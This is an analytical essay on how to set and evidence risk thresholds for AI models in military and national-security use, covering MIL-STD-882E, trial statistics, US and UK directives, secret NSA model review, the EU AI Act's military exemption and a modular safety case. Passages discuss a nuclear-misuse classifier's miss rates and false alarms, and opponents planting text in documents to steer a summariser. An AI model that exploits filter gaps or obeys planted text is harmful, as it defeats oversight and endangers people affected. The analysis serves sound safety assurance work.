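The US armed forces assess risk with a table from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. The department changed the standard in 2023, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*. Engineers rate each hazard by how bad the resulting accident could be and how likely it is over the life of the system. The standard's definition of software includes commercial and reused products, so a model bought off the shelf isn't exempt.

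| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

"Catastrophic" covers any accident that could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. "Improbable" generally means less than one in a million. A hazard that could kill someone never rates as Low unless engineers eliminate it. The top category has no upper limit, however, so it includes both an accident that could kill one pilot and one that could kill 150 children.

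Because the rows describe the whole life of a system, the rating depends on how much people use it, and can change even if the failure rate per use carries over exactly from one setting to another. If a model makes a fatal mistake once in 100,000 uses, a small clinic that consults it 50 times before replacing it has a 0.05% chance of a death, which fits "Remote" and rates as Serious. A headquarters that uses the same model 1,000 times a day for a year should expect three or four deaths, which fits "Probable" and rates as High.

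The rating determines which official must accept the risk before anyone is exposed to it. Under the department's acquisition rules, a programme manager can accept Low and Medium risks. Serious risks go to the executive in charge of a group of programmes, and High risks go to the service's acquisition chief. A representative of the users must also agree to Serious and High risks. The matrix doesn't forbid any level of risk, so the military threshold is often an official's approval rather than a numerical limit. A civilian developer's decision to release a model can't substitute for that approval.

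The standard also ranks safeguards by effectiveness. Eliminating the hazard through design comes first, followed by design changes that reduce the risk, engineered protective features and warning devices. Procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and engineers should avoid relying on them alone where an accident could kill or seriously injure someone. An instruction that an officer must check every summary is a procedure, so the Pentagon's own ranking puts this kind of human review in the weakest class of protection.

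### How many trials a threshold needs

If a model fails with probability p on each trial, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it has no failures in n trials, the upper limit on p at 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate they can rule out |
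|---|---|
| 300 | Above 1% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% |
| 30,000 | Above 0.01% |
| 300,000 | Above 0.001% |

To pass such a test reliably, a model has to be far better than the threshold. A model whose true failure rate is 0.05%, half the permitted 0.1%, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. For a 90% chance, it would need a failure rate of about 0.0035%, roughly 1/28 of the limit. The tester can still support the claim after a single failure, but the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so this takes about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000.

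Ten experts who each grade 100 answers a day would need 300 days to grade 300,000 trials. In the 30 days that the Pentagon allows between a model's public release and its military use, they could grade only 30,000, too few to support a limit stricter than 0.01%. A program could grade the answers faster, but if it overlooks half of the failures, the bound on the failure rate doubles to 6/n.

A second, independent check can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose the limit is one undetected error in 100,000, and a separate program compares every coordinate with a map. If 3,000 trials show that the model errs less than once in 1,000, and the program finds all of 300 planted errors, then it misses fewer than one in 100. Together, these results support the limit with 3,300 trials instead of 300,000, though at about 90% confidence. The calculation doesn't hold if the program and the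 model tend to fail on the same cases, as Ariane 5's main and backup computers did.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Rewording 300 scenarios a thousand times each produces 300,000 prompts, but if the model tends to fail on either every wording of a scenario or none, those prompts give little more evidence than 300 independent trials would. The assumption also fails when an opponent picks the inputs, no matter how many random trials came before.

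### Rules about realistic conditions

The Department of Defense's current directive on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, January 2023), requires tests in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. It also requires new tests if machine learning changes how the system operates. A developer's civilian results can't meet the first requirement, because nobody collected them against such an adversary.

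The directive contains no maximum failure rate. Its original 2012 purpose, as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Weapons autonomy*, was to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. The causes of failure it listed included human error, coding errors and enemy cyberattacks. Because the directive is about weapons, it may well not cover a model that summarises reports for the officer who selects a target, even though a mistake in the summary can cause the same deaths as a weapon failure.

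Britain relies more on a written argument. Defence Standard 00-56 requires suppliers to provide a safety case showing that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment, so an argument about the model in general would not meet it. Senior officers called duty holders are personally responsible for keeping the risk to life tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The Ministry of Defence created this role after a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. An official inquiry found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for 30 years.

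The UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, covers AI from planning to disposal and requires each major part of the ministry to appoint a senior officer responsible for it. It sensibly doesn't set one failure rate for all military AI, because a rate strict enough for weapons would needlessly keep a translation tool out of service.

### Whose harm counts

In most civilian uses, any injury counts against the system. An army has to distinguish between harm to its own forces, to civilians and to the enemy, so it can't use a single number for acceptable risk.

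MIL-STD-882E is suited mainly to accidents. It defines a mishap as an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage, and includes harm to the public as well as to military personnel. Killing an enemy soldier in a lawful attack is intentional, so it isn't a mishap. A weapon that fails to stop him may be the greater danger, because he can then kill the soldiers it was meant to protect.

Civilians living near a target such as a missile launcher are in a weaker position than the soldiers, because nobody represents those civilians in the procedure for accepting risk. The user representative, who must agree to Serious and High risks, comes from a command or agency, usually the one whose people will use the equipment.

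The law of war protects that family without setting a maximum failure rate. It prohibits an attack if the commander expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Lawyers judge this separately for each attack, from the information reasonably available beforehand. An attack that everyone expects to kill two civilians in order to destroy an empty truck is very probably unlawful, even if the model, the missile and the crew all perform perfectly. An attack that kills ten people because a bus arrives without warning may be lawful if the commander took every feasible precaution. Counting civilian deaths per strike would rank the second attack as worse, although it is more likely to be lawful.

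The rule can't be met on average either. Ninety-nine restrained attacks don't excuse an excessive one, whereas under a 1% limit on failures that attack would be acceptable. The rule also sets no fixed ratio between lives and military advantage, so a developer couldn't translate it into a pass mark.

Measured failure rates still matter legally, because a commander must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. If a developer has published that its model omits an important fact in one summary in 50, an officer would find it hard to justify relying on a single unchecked summary. Military users can therefore treat civilian evidence as a warning even where it can't show that the model is safe enough for them.

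### The argument for speed

The Department of War (2026) stated its position on AI risk in a strategy memo dated 9 January: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI surge is a reckless, unviable defense strategy*). Holland & Knight list test and evaluation and certification among the memo's "blockers". A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*, can waive any requirement that slows AI delivery unless a statute imposes it. MIL-STD-882E and Directive 3000.09 are department rules, so in principle the board could waive parts of both.

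There is a serious argument behind this, because most safety thresholds count the harm a tool causes and ignore the harm it prevents. Imagine that roadside bombs hit ten in every 1,000 supply convoys. With a model choosing the routes, they hit four, one of them because the model picked a bad road. A limit of one convoy lost to a model error in 10,000 would ban this tool, and six more convoys in every 1,000 would be hit as a result. If the army runs 100 convoys a month, five months of extra testing would mean three more convoys hit. Deaths in those convoys are as bad as deaths caused by a model error, but no investigator will attribute them to the delay.

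An army also has an enemy who won't wait for it to finish testing. If the enemy's forces find and strike targets faster, an army that tests carefully may have fewer accidents but still lose the battle, or fail to deter the war. The memo expects people to learn from use, and GovCIO quotes its call to "weaponize learning speed". The Patriot software that reached Dhahran a day late gives some support to the case for speed.

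But the convoy argument works only if someone knows that the figure with the tool is four and not fourteen, and the purpose of testing is to find that out. Field use reveals common, visible errors quickly but rare ones slowly. If half of a month's 100 convoys used the model, the army should expect about 0.5 hits among the 50 without it and 0.2 among the 50 with it, which is far too few to tell whether it helps. The Patriot correction also depended on data recorded by the Israeli crews.

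A general preference for speed also covers very different tools. Fast deployment makes sense for a model that drafts supply forms, because someone can correct its errors the next day. It makes much less sense for a model that ranks targets, because soldiers benefit from the time saved while foreign civilians bear much of the risk. The existing rules already allow for urgency by letting a senior official accept a High risk to field something valuable. Waiving the assessment saves time, but the official then does not know how large a risk he is accepting.

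Inkstick criticises the Pentagon's strategy for measuring success by the rate of adoption rather than by reliability. The objection is fair, since the monthly metrics that Holland & Knight describe cover deployment speed and cycle time. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) adds that the document doesn't mention ethical use but doesn't explicitly withdraw the department's preference for human control either, so commanders may interpret it differently. According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, a later strategy for warships and Marine units makes the same trade-off between adoption and reliability. It calls for language models on board that keep working when communications are cut off, but a faulty model would be hardest to replace in those conditions.

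### Who should set the threshold

Khlaaf and Myers West object to who chooses the acceptable level of risk more than to any particular number. They argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have cited a race with China and speculative dangers to human survival to justify lower safety thresholds for military AI. In their view, this lets developers who profit from adoption make life-and-death decisions that legislatures and regulators should make after public debate.

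An arms race doesn't have to push safety limits aside, as the example of Chauncey Starr shows. Starr, an American engineer who pioneered the analysis of nuclear risk, had helped develop the bomb dropped on Hiroshima and thought President Truman was right to use it. Yet during the arms race with the Soviet Union, he proposed that nuclear power should cause at most 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of everyday life, with a design target at least a thousand times lower. He held that in a democracy the technologist's job is to measure the risk, and society then decides how much to accept.

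Khlaaf and Myers West also reject the standard that an AI system is safe enough if it does as well as an average person. They argue that AI failures are different from human ones and harder to predict, so people's experience of human error is a poor guide to them. This conflicts with the convoy example, which compares the results with and without the tool. That comparison is surely relevant to whether an army should want the tool, but it doesn't settle whether the risk is acceptable. Copies of one model can all make the same mistake at the same time, whereas human analysts tend to make different ones, and an average error rate doesn't show that difference.

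They believe that weaker thresholds could also leave the United States worse off against China, because an enemy could exploit unreliable systems. That is plausible given how easily people have attacked language models, but it is an untested prediction about rivalry between states.

Their history is somewhat oversimplified. Voters never chose the risk levels in the Pentagon's matrix, and officials set the limit for nuclear weapons largely out of public view. But an accountable official was responsible for those thresholds, and no such official is responsible for a company's internal release decision. The argument also applies to developers who are stricter than the government. When Anthropic refused to let Claude direct autonomous weapons, a private company was setting a threshold, however good its reasons. It would be better for the developer to publish what it knows about its model's failures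 and for Congress, or officials who answer to Congress, to decide which uses those failures rule out.

### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The memorandum requires "rigorous security and functionality measures" for AI across the national security agencies. These include test, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV), which defence bodies use to check that a system does what it should in its real setting. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the requirement as a departure from the administration's earlier guidance.

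He is right that the president now explicitly requires testing, which makes it harder for the department to treat testing as just a blocker. But the same memorandum directs agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay", and it doesn't specify what should happen when a model is ready before its tests are. It also rescinds the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) therefore describes the new memorandum as reversing several oversight requirements.

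The testing in the memorandum has a narrower purpose than the word "rigorous" suggests. It covers confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability. Cloud approvals already cover the security properties of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and interoperability is about systems working together. Only reliability clearly concerns whether a model's answers are right. It is defined as performance as required "under given conditions", so a result from civilian conditions wouldn't establish it for military ones. The introduction credits AI with helping to minimise harm to civilians, but the testing clause doesn't require anyone to measure that harm.

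The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. That deadline fell in early September, when *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, urged the department to build human control into the technology instead of relying on a new definition. No revised directive appears to be public. Standard TEVV methods were due a month later, but they go first to two White House officials and may be classified, so outsiders might not know whether the department met that deadline.

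DefenseScoop notes that the department has disclosed little about how it applies even the existing directive to particular weapons. A Pentagon statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* places responsibility for lawful use on the operator and the chain of command, not on the software. But an operator can't take responsibility in any useful sense for a failure rate that nobody has told him. The statement also claims that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. That is hard to reconcile with the directive itself, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

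Whoever writes the TEVV methods will, in practice, set the risk thresholds. If a method calls for 3,000 trials, it can't support a limit stricter than 0.1%, even if a commander wants one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes setting thresholds openly, by using standard AI safety thresholds in procurement.

Congress has begun to make some of these decisions itself. LawAI reports that the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee has approved text that would write the directive's weapon reviews into law, along with testing in realistic environments against adaptive adversaries. If the text passes, the Barrier Removal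 Board could no longer waive them.

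## From military and secret testing to civilian use

A school or bank choosing an AI model may find it reassuring that an army already uses it or that an intelligence agency tested it before release. In one case, involving nuclear weapons, secret expertise has clearly made a public chatbot safer, and outsiders can examine some of the results.

### A nuclear-weapons filter built without sharing secrets

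Anthropic wants Claude to explain reactors to physics students without helping anyone build a bomb. The people who know best which questions suggest someone is trying to build one do secret work, and in the United States many of them work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet for dangerous nuclear knowledge in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed that no leading AI model had been placed in a top secret environment before.

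After a year of tests, Anthropic and the NNSA started building a classifier that picks out worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains that the NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish these conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA kept the list's secrecy level low enough for Anthropic to read it, and Anthropic used the list to build the classifier.

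They then had to test the classifier without the NNSA revealing its secrets or Anthropic handing over its customers' conversations. Anthropic used example prompts from the agency to generate artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran them through the classifier, and the NNSA checked the labels. Anthropic then made corrections and repeated the cycle.

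The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. It therefore missed 5.2%, or about one in 19. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures also reveal what share of the prompts, h, was harmful:

0.948 × h + 1 × (1 − h) = 0.962, so h ≈ 0.73

Nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, but almost all real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless. False alarms therefore matter far more in real use than in the test, which measured them poorly. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and finding no false alarms among 80 prompts rules out only false-alarm rates above about 4%. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, and one nuclear conversation in 1,000 is harmful. In 100,000 nuclear conversations, it would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag 999 others, so about 11 in 12 of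 its flags would be mistaken.

The classifier did raise false alarms once Anthropic ran it on part of Claude's real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that only discussed the news. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless.

The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were deliberately sending worrying prompts and didn't know it was running. This is better evidence than a test on artificial prompts, but someone really trying to build a weapon would probably try harder to hide it. Anthropic says the classifier works well in real use but gives no detection rate, which would be hard to measure because nobody knows how many dangerous conversations it missed.

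The NNSA's knowledge carried over because it was about the hazard, nuclear weapons. The physics of a bomb is the same whether it comes up in a government laboratory or a public chatbot, and so are many of the signs that someone is trying to build one. Anthropic still needed new evidence about how the classifier handled public conversations. It also planned to share the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

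### The executive order of June 2026

Government testers can also examine a whole model before the public gets it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking tasks. On 2 June President Trump signed an order on such models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gives the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department. A military body therefore helps decide how civilian models reach the public.

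The order creates a category called "covered frontier model" for models whose ability to carry out cyber operations exceeds a threshold, but it doesn't say what the threshold is. The NSA and other agencies set it through a classified testing process, and the NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models exceed it.

The order also calls for a voluntary framework with three parts. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on counts as covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. It can also help choose these partners. The order states that nothing in this section of the order authorises a compulsory licence, but Breaking Defense (2026) notes that developers can't opt out of the NSA's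 oversight.

The tests the order requires are about hacking and don't cover whether a model gives sound medical advice or how it treats a child. A model could fall well below the threshold and still be a terrible tutor, or exceed it and be acceptable if its safeguards work. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to security against threats like cyberattacks. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* makes a similar point about the finished framework, based on what has leaked to the press.

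Outsiders may learn very little. The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model will exceed the threshold, and that the public can't comment on the criteria. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the White House decided not to publish the framework and gives the details only to participating companies.

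The government already had a civilian testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which published some of its results, including security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In June there were reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing. In a letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible.

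### How the scheme has worked

The government began intervening before the framework was ready. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration wanted to approve access customer by customer. On 8 July Axios reported that OpenAI had permission for a broad launch.

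The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues from these events that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The Center is a left-leaning policy group and a harsh critic of the president, but concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its main point is persuasive because a company that has just watched a competitor lose its product will find it hard to refuse a request. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that the government can now suspend a leading product with little warning, under criteria the public has never seen.

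The agencies finished the framework around its 1 August deadline. Since then, outsiders have learned about it mainly from officials' remarks, leaks and a lawsuit. In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models, but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents. It argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* that an administration that has retaliated against AI companies hasn't earned blind trust. The government released 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that almost nobody knew what the framework contained. The government later refused to produce key documents despite an agreement with Protect Democracy,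 according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that in mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covers and whether developers may also share those models with foreign governments.

In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published on 6 December, VandeHei (2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If he is right, the review is more than a formality. But he doesn't name the models or explain what was wrong with them, so developers can't use these decisions to improve their own tests, and customers can't use them to choose a model.

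### Evidence the reader can't inspect

Suppose a hospital learns that a model has "completed government review". This could mean that the NSA found no dangerous abilities, that it found some but considered the safeguards good enough, or that the model fell below the threshold and got no further attention. The hospital can't tell which happened, or whether the NSA tested the same version that the hospital plans to install.

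Even a hospital that trusts the NSA completely would need to know how many problems the review misses. Suppose developers submit 20 models, four of them with a serious flaw. If the review stops three of those four, one of the 17 models that reach the public is flawed, or about 6%. If it stops none, the share is 20%, but the hospital sees the same approval in both cases.

There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. The test questions may contain working methods of attack, and a developer who knew them could train its model to pass. A detailed list of one model's weaknesses would also help an enemy. But these reasons don't apply to the version tested, the subjects covered, the number of trials, or how many planted flaws the reviewers found. Anthropic could publish the nuclear classifier's detection rate without revealing any of the NNSA's indicators.

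The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that specialists with security clearances assess the standards. They would work at government-funded research centres that take no money from AI developers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP. The paper also recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

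Cleared assessors could find errors that the hospital can't look for itself, but many of these centres work for the Defense Department, so they are less independent of the NSA than of the developers. Anyone can read FedRAMP's requirements and find out what an approval covers. With a secret standard, cleared assessors would give the hospital more reason to trust an approval, but the hospital still wouldn't know what it covered.

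Senator Budd's request would help civilian customers more, because CAISI could publish what it tested and what it found. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and allow courts to review any restriction on a model. Court review would mostly protect developers from abuse of power, but disclosure could also help customers if it included test results. Until customers can see such results, a hospital should not count the secret review as evidence in its safety case.

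### A military tool lent to the police

A military system can also reach civilians directly, a situation the European Union's AI Act covers. Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the Act as essentially a product safety law, with stricter requirements for higher-risk systems. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, part of the law's preamble, explains the exemption on the grounds that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states and that public international law applies to military activity.

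Suppose an army uses a tool built on a general model to read intelligence reports and suggest which people are connected. A police force then borrows it for a month to investigate a series of robberies. The army's use remains exempt, but the Act applies to the police from the first day they use the tool. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* quotes a legal researcher who says that even brief civilian use is enough for the Act to apply. The duties under the Act depend on what the police do with the tool.

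| Police use | Likely treatment under the Act |
|---|---|
| Translating seized messages | Probably not high-risk |
| Evaluating how reliable a piece of evidence is | High-risk |
| Assessing the risk that a suspect will reoffend, based on more than a profile | High-risk |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime from a profile alone | Prohibited |

Recital 24 makes whoever uses a military system for another purpose, here the police, responsible for complying with the Act, unless the system already complies. For a high-risk use, the police would have to monitor the tool, keep its logs and have competent people oversee it. Because they gave the tool a new high-risk purpose, they might also count as its provider. Providers have heavier duties, including managing risks, documenting the training data and the tool's accuracy, and showing before use that the tool meets the requirements. If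 a manufacturer had sold the tool to both armies and police from the start, the manufacturer would have had to comply. The Act's duties take effect in stages, so the police must also check which ones are already in force.

The police may be unable to meet these requirements. Tech Policy Press notes that military systems may have learned from classified data, or from data about people who never consented. Police officers without the right clearance can't document classified data, and the army's assurance that the tool works well isn't a substitute for that documentation. The Act therefore requires much of the new evidence that an engineer would want anyway.

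The Act separately requires the developer of the general model inside the tool to document the model and give information to companies that build on it. Developers of the most capable models must also test for and reduce large-scale risks. These duties apply when the developer offers the model on the EU market, even if an army uses it. The police can start from the resulting documents, but these describe the model before the army retrained it and connected it to its own data. The Act is less clear about models that developers supply only to armies, because its military exemption mentions AI systems but not models.

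The boundary is also unclear if the police borrow the tool to look for terrorists. The government might call this national security, which is exempt from the Act, while a court might call it ordinary policing. Verfassungsblog warns that the distinction is hard to draw in practice and that the Act does too little to resolve it. Data protection law offers some protection where the Act doesn't apply, because it covers most systems that process Europeans' personal data. Data protection law also exempts national security, though Verfassungsblog argues this exemption has limits.

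### Soldiers and the public

Suppose an army has used a model for two years without a serious incident. Its users are adults whom the army has vetted and trained. They use the model for particular jobs, and their supervisors can check the logs and discipline anyone who misuses it. A public chatbot's users might include a 13-year-old, a man who hasn't slept for three days and thinks the chatbot loves him, or a fraudster who wants 500 convincing fake bank letters. Few if any of the army's users are like this, so its record provides almost no evidence about how the model would behave with them.

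Some soldiers become distressed, but too few may tell the model for the army to learn much about how well it responds. Suppose that ten of the army's 100,000 conversations involve a soldier at risk of suicide, and the model handles all ten well. At 95% confidence, its failure rate in such conversations could still be as high as about 26%. A company offering the model to the public would need far more of these cases, including some with children, for whom the army has no data.

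Soldiers are also unlikely to attempt fraud on a military network, because they have been vetted and the army logs every prompt. The absence of fraud there is therefore evidence that the army's vetting and monitoring work, and doesn't show that the model would refuse to help a fraudster.

Unfair treatment is harder to notice because the army may not count it as a failure. Suppose a tool for spotting suspicious people at a checkpoint wrongly flags 1% of innocent travellers. The army may accept this if each mistake delays someone by five minutes. If police run the same tool on a city of one million people, it will flag about 10,000 innocent residents, and some of them may face searches or a permanent entry in a police file.

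The 1% average could also hide a much higher rate for one ethnic group. Statewatch's *Cop out* warns that AI can make discriminatory policing look objective, and cites a study of 12 EU countries that found ethnic disparities in parts of their criminal justice systems. A developer can measure error rates for each group, but it can't learn much about the groups in a European city from data that an army collected abroad. Statewatch adds that removing bias from the software wouldn't change how the police use it.

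A model that an army has tuned to refuse less may be worse for the public for the same reason that it suits the army. If a company sold that version as a general assistant, the model would also explain tripwires to anonymous users, so its high score for answering military questions would be a reason for concern. But some civilian customers have needs closer to the army's. A bomb-disposal squad also has trained, supervised users with good reason to ask about explosives, so the army's evidence might be a sensible starting point for the squad's safety case.

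### What carries back

Knowledge of a model's dangerous abilities carries over to civilian use as easily as knowledge of its weaknesses carries over to a military version. If secret testers get a model to write a working attack on a power station's software, a public version built from the same weights can very probably write one too. Its developer should assume so until tests show otherwise.

Government testers may also find security flaws, and fixing a flaw in the shared model can protect everyone who uses it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave both institutes access to its systems at various stages of development. Their testers, who have expertise in areas such as cybersecurity and intelligence, found weaknesses that Anthropic then addressed.

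These benefits depend on the finding reaching someone who can act on it. The June order sets up a clearinghouse to check reports of software flaws and help distribute the repairs. But the order requires agencies to share their assessments of models only "as appropriate". The NSA both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so it may prefer to keep a useful flaw secret.

Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google recently told the NSA and CAISI that their AI was making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. VandeHei reports that the NSA then issued a public warning and detailed guidelines sooner than even the companies had expected.

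A hospital can reasonably act on this warning without seeing the secret evidence behind it, because if the NSA is wrong, the hospital has upgraded its encryption earlier than necessary. But patients could be hurt if the NSA wrongly assured the hospital that a model was safe, so the hospital should demand much better evidence before relying on such an assurance.

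## A safety case with a shared core and a separate part for each use

A developer that sells one model to a health agency and an intelligence unit could write the part of the safety case about the model once and let each customer add a part about its own use. This would avoid writing two complete safety cases with much of the same text. The result is a modular safety case, like the military argument that contains a converted airliner's civil certificate. No comparable safety case for a foundation model in military service appears to be public.

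### Modules and their assumptions

A module is a self-contained part of a safety case. It has a claim, the argument and evidence for it, and a written list of the assumptions under which the claim holds. Anyone who reuses the module has to show that each assumption is true in the new setting. If one is false, the module does not support the claim there, even though the module itself has no errors.

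Suppliers of car electronics often don't know which cars their parts will go into, so the industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, lets them develop a part as a "safety element out of context". The supplier records its assumptions about what a car will need from the part. The maker of a braking chip might assume, for example, that the car switches to a backup within 10 milliseconds when the chip reports a fault. The car maker later checks these assumptions against the actual car. If the backup takes 50 milliseconds, the car maker can install a faster one, ask for a different chip, or show by analysis that the delay does no harm. A similar record of the highest horizontal speed the guidance code could handle would have warned the Ariane 5 engineers.

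Somebody also has to describe the new setting in enough detail to compare it with the list. The British manual for military aircraft, with its stated boundaries of use, is a good example. A checklist for an AI model could cover its operating context in a similar way.

### A summariser for a health agency and an intelligence unit

In this invented example, a public health agency uses version 4.1 of a foundation model to summarise reports, and an intelligence unit wants to use it for the same task.

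| | Health agency | Intelligence unit |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Spot outbreaks early | Describe places and people to commanders |
| Users | Epidemiologists in office hours | Analysts working around the clock |
| Data | Hospital and laboratory reports in English | Intercepts, captured documents and agents' reports in English and Arabic |
| Connected systems | The agency's archive, on a cloud service | A target database, on a classified network |
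| Opponents | Hardly any | A state that writes some of the documents |
| Rules | Public health and privacy law | The law of war and secrecy rules |

The agency's top claim might read:

> When trained epidemiologists use version 4.1 to summarise hospital and laboratory reports in English, and check each summary against the original, fewer than one report in 10,000 has a summary error that makes the agency fail to respond to an outbreak or respond late.

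The intelligence unit needs a different one:

> When trained analysts use version 4.1 to summarise intercepts, captured documents and agents' reports in English and Arabic, and check each summary within the unit's deadlines, summary errors mislead a commander about a place or person in fewer than one report in 100,000. Text that an opponent plants in a document cannot make the software send, change or delete anything.

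The last sentence includes no failure rate because an average rate means little when an opponent picks the documents. An engineer can instead verify the sentence's claim by inspecting the software's permissions.

Both claims are about people and software working together. The shared core supports only a smaller claim, that version 4.1 leaves out or misstates an important fact in fewer than one summary in 1,000. The evidence is 3,000 graded summaries without a mistake, which is just enough under the 3/n rule. The agency also planted 30 errors in summaries, and its epidemiologists found them all, so they miss fewer than about one in ten. Multiplying the two limits gives the agency's figure of one in 10,000, at about 90% confidence, if the model's own errors are as easy to spot as the planted ones.

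The unit can now sort the agency's evidence.

| Evidence from the agency | Status for the unit | Reason or check |
|---|---|---|
| Model identity: digital fingerprint and training record | Reusable | A matching fingerprint shows that the unit has the same file |
| Dangerous-capability tests that the model passed, showing an ability | Reusable | The same weights still have the ability |
| Dangerous-capability tests that it failed | Reusable after a check | Repeat them with the unit's tools and documents connected |
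| Accuracy: 3,000 graded summaries | Reusable after a check | Grade a sample of the unit's own reports, separately by language and source |
| Refusal tests | Void | The agency marked them by its own rules on what to answer |
| Filters | Void | They run on the cloud service, and the unit's network doesn't have them |
| Monitoring | Void | The developer can't see the unit's prompts |
| User training | Void | The unit has different staff and less time |
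| Risk threshold | Void | A different official has to accept a different risk |

Evidence that is void for the unit is still good evidence for the agency, and the unit can reuse parts of some of it. The unit can't use the refusal score, but it can mark the model's recorded answers again under its own rules.

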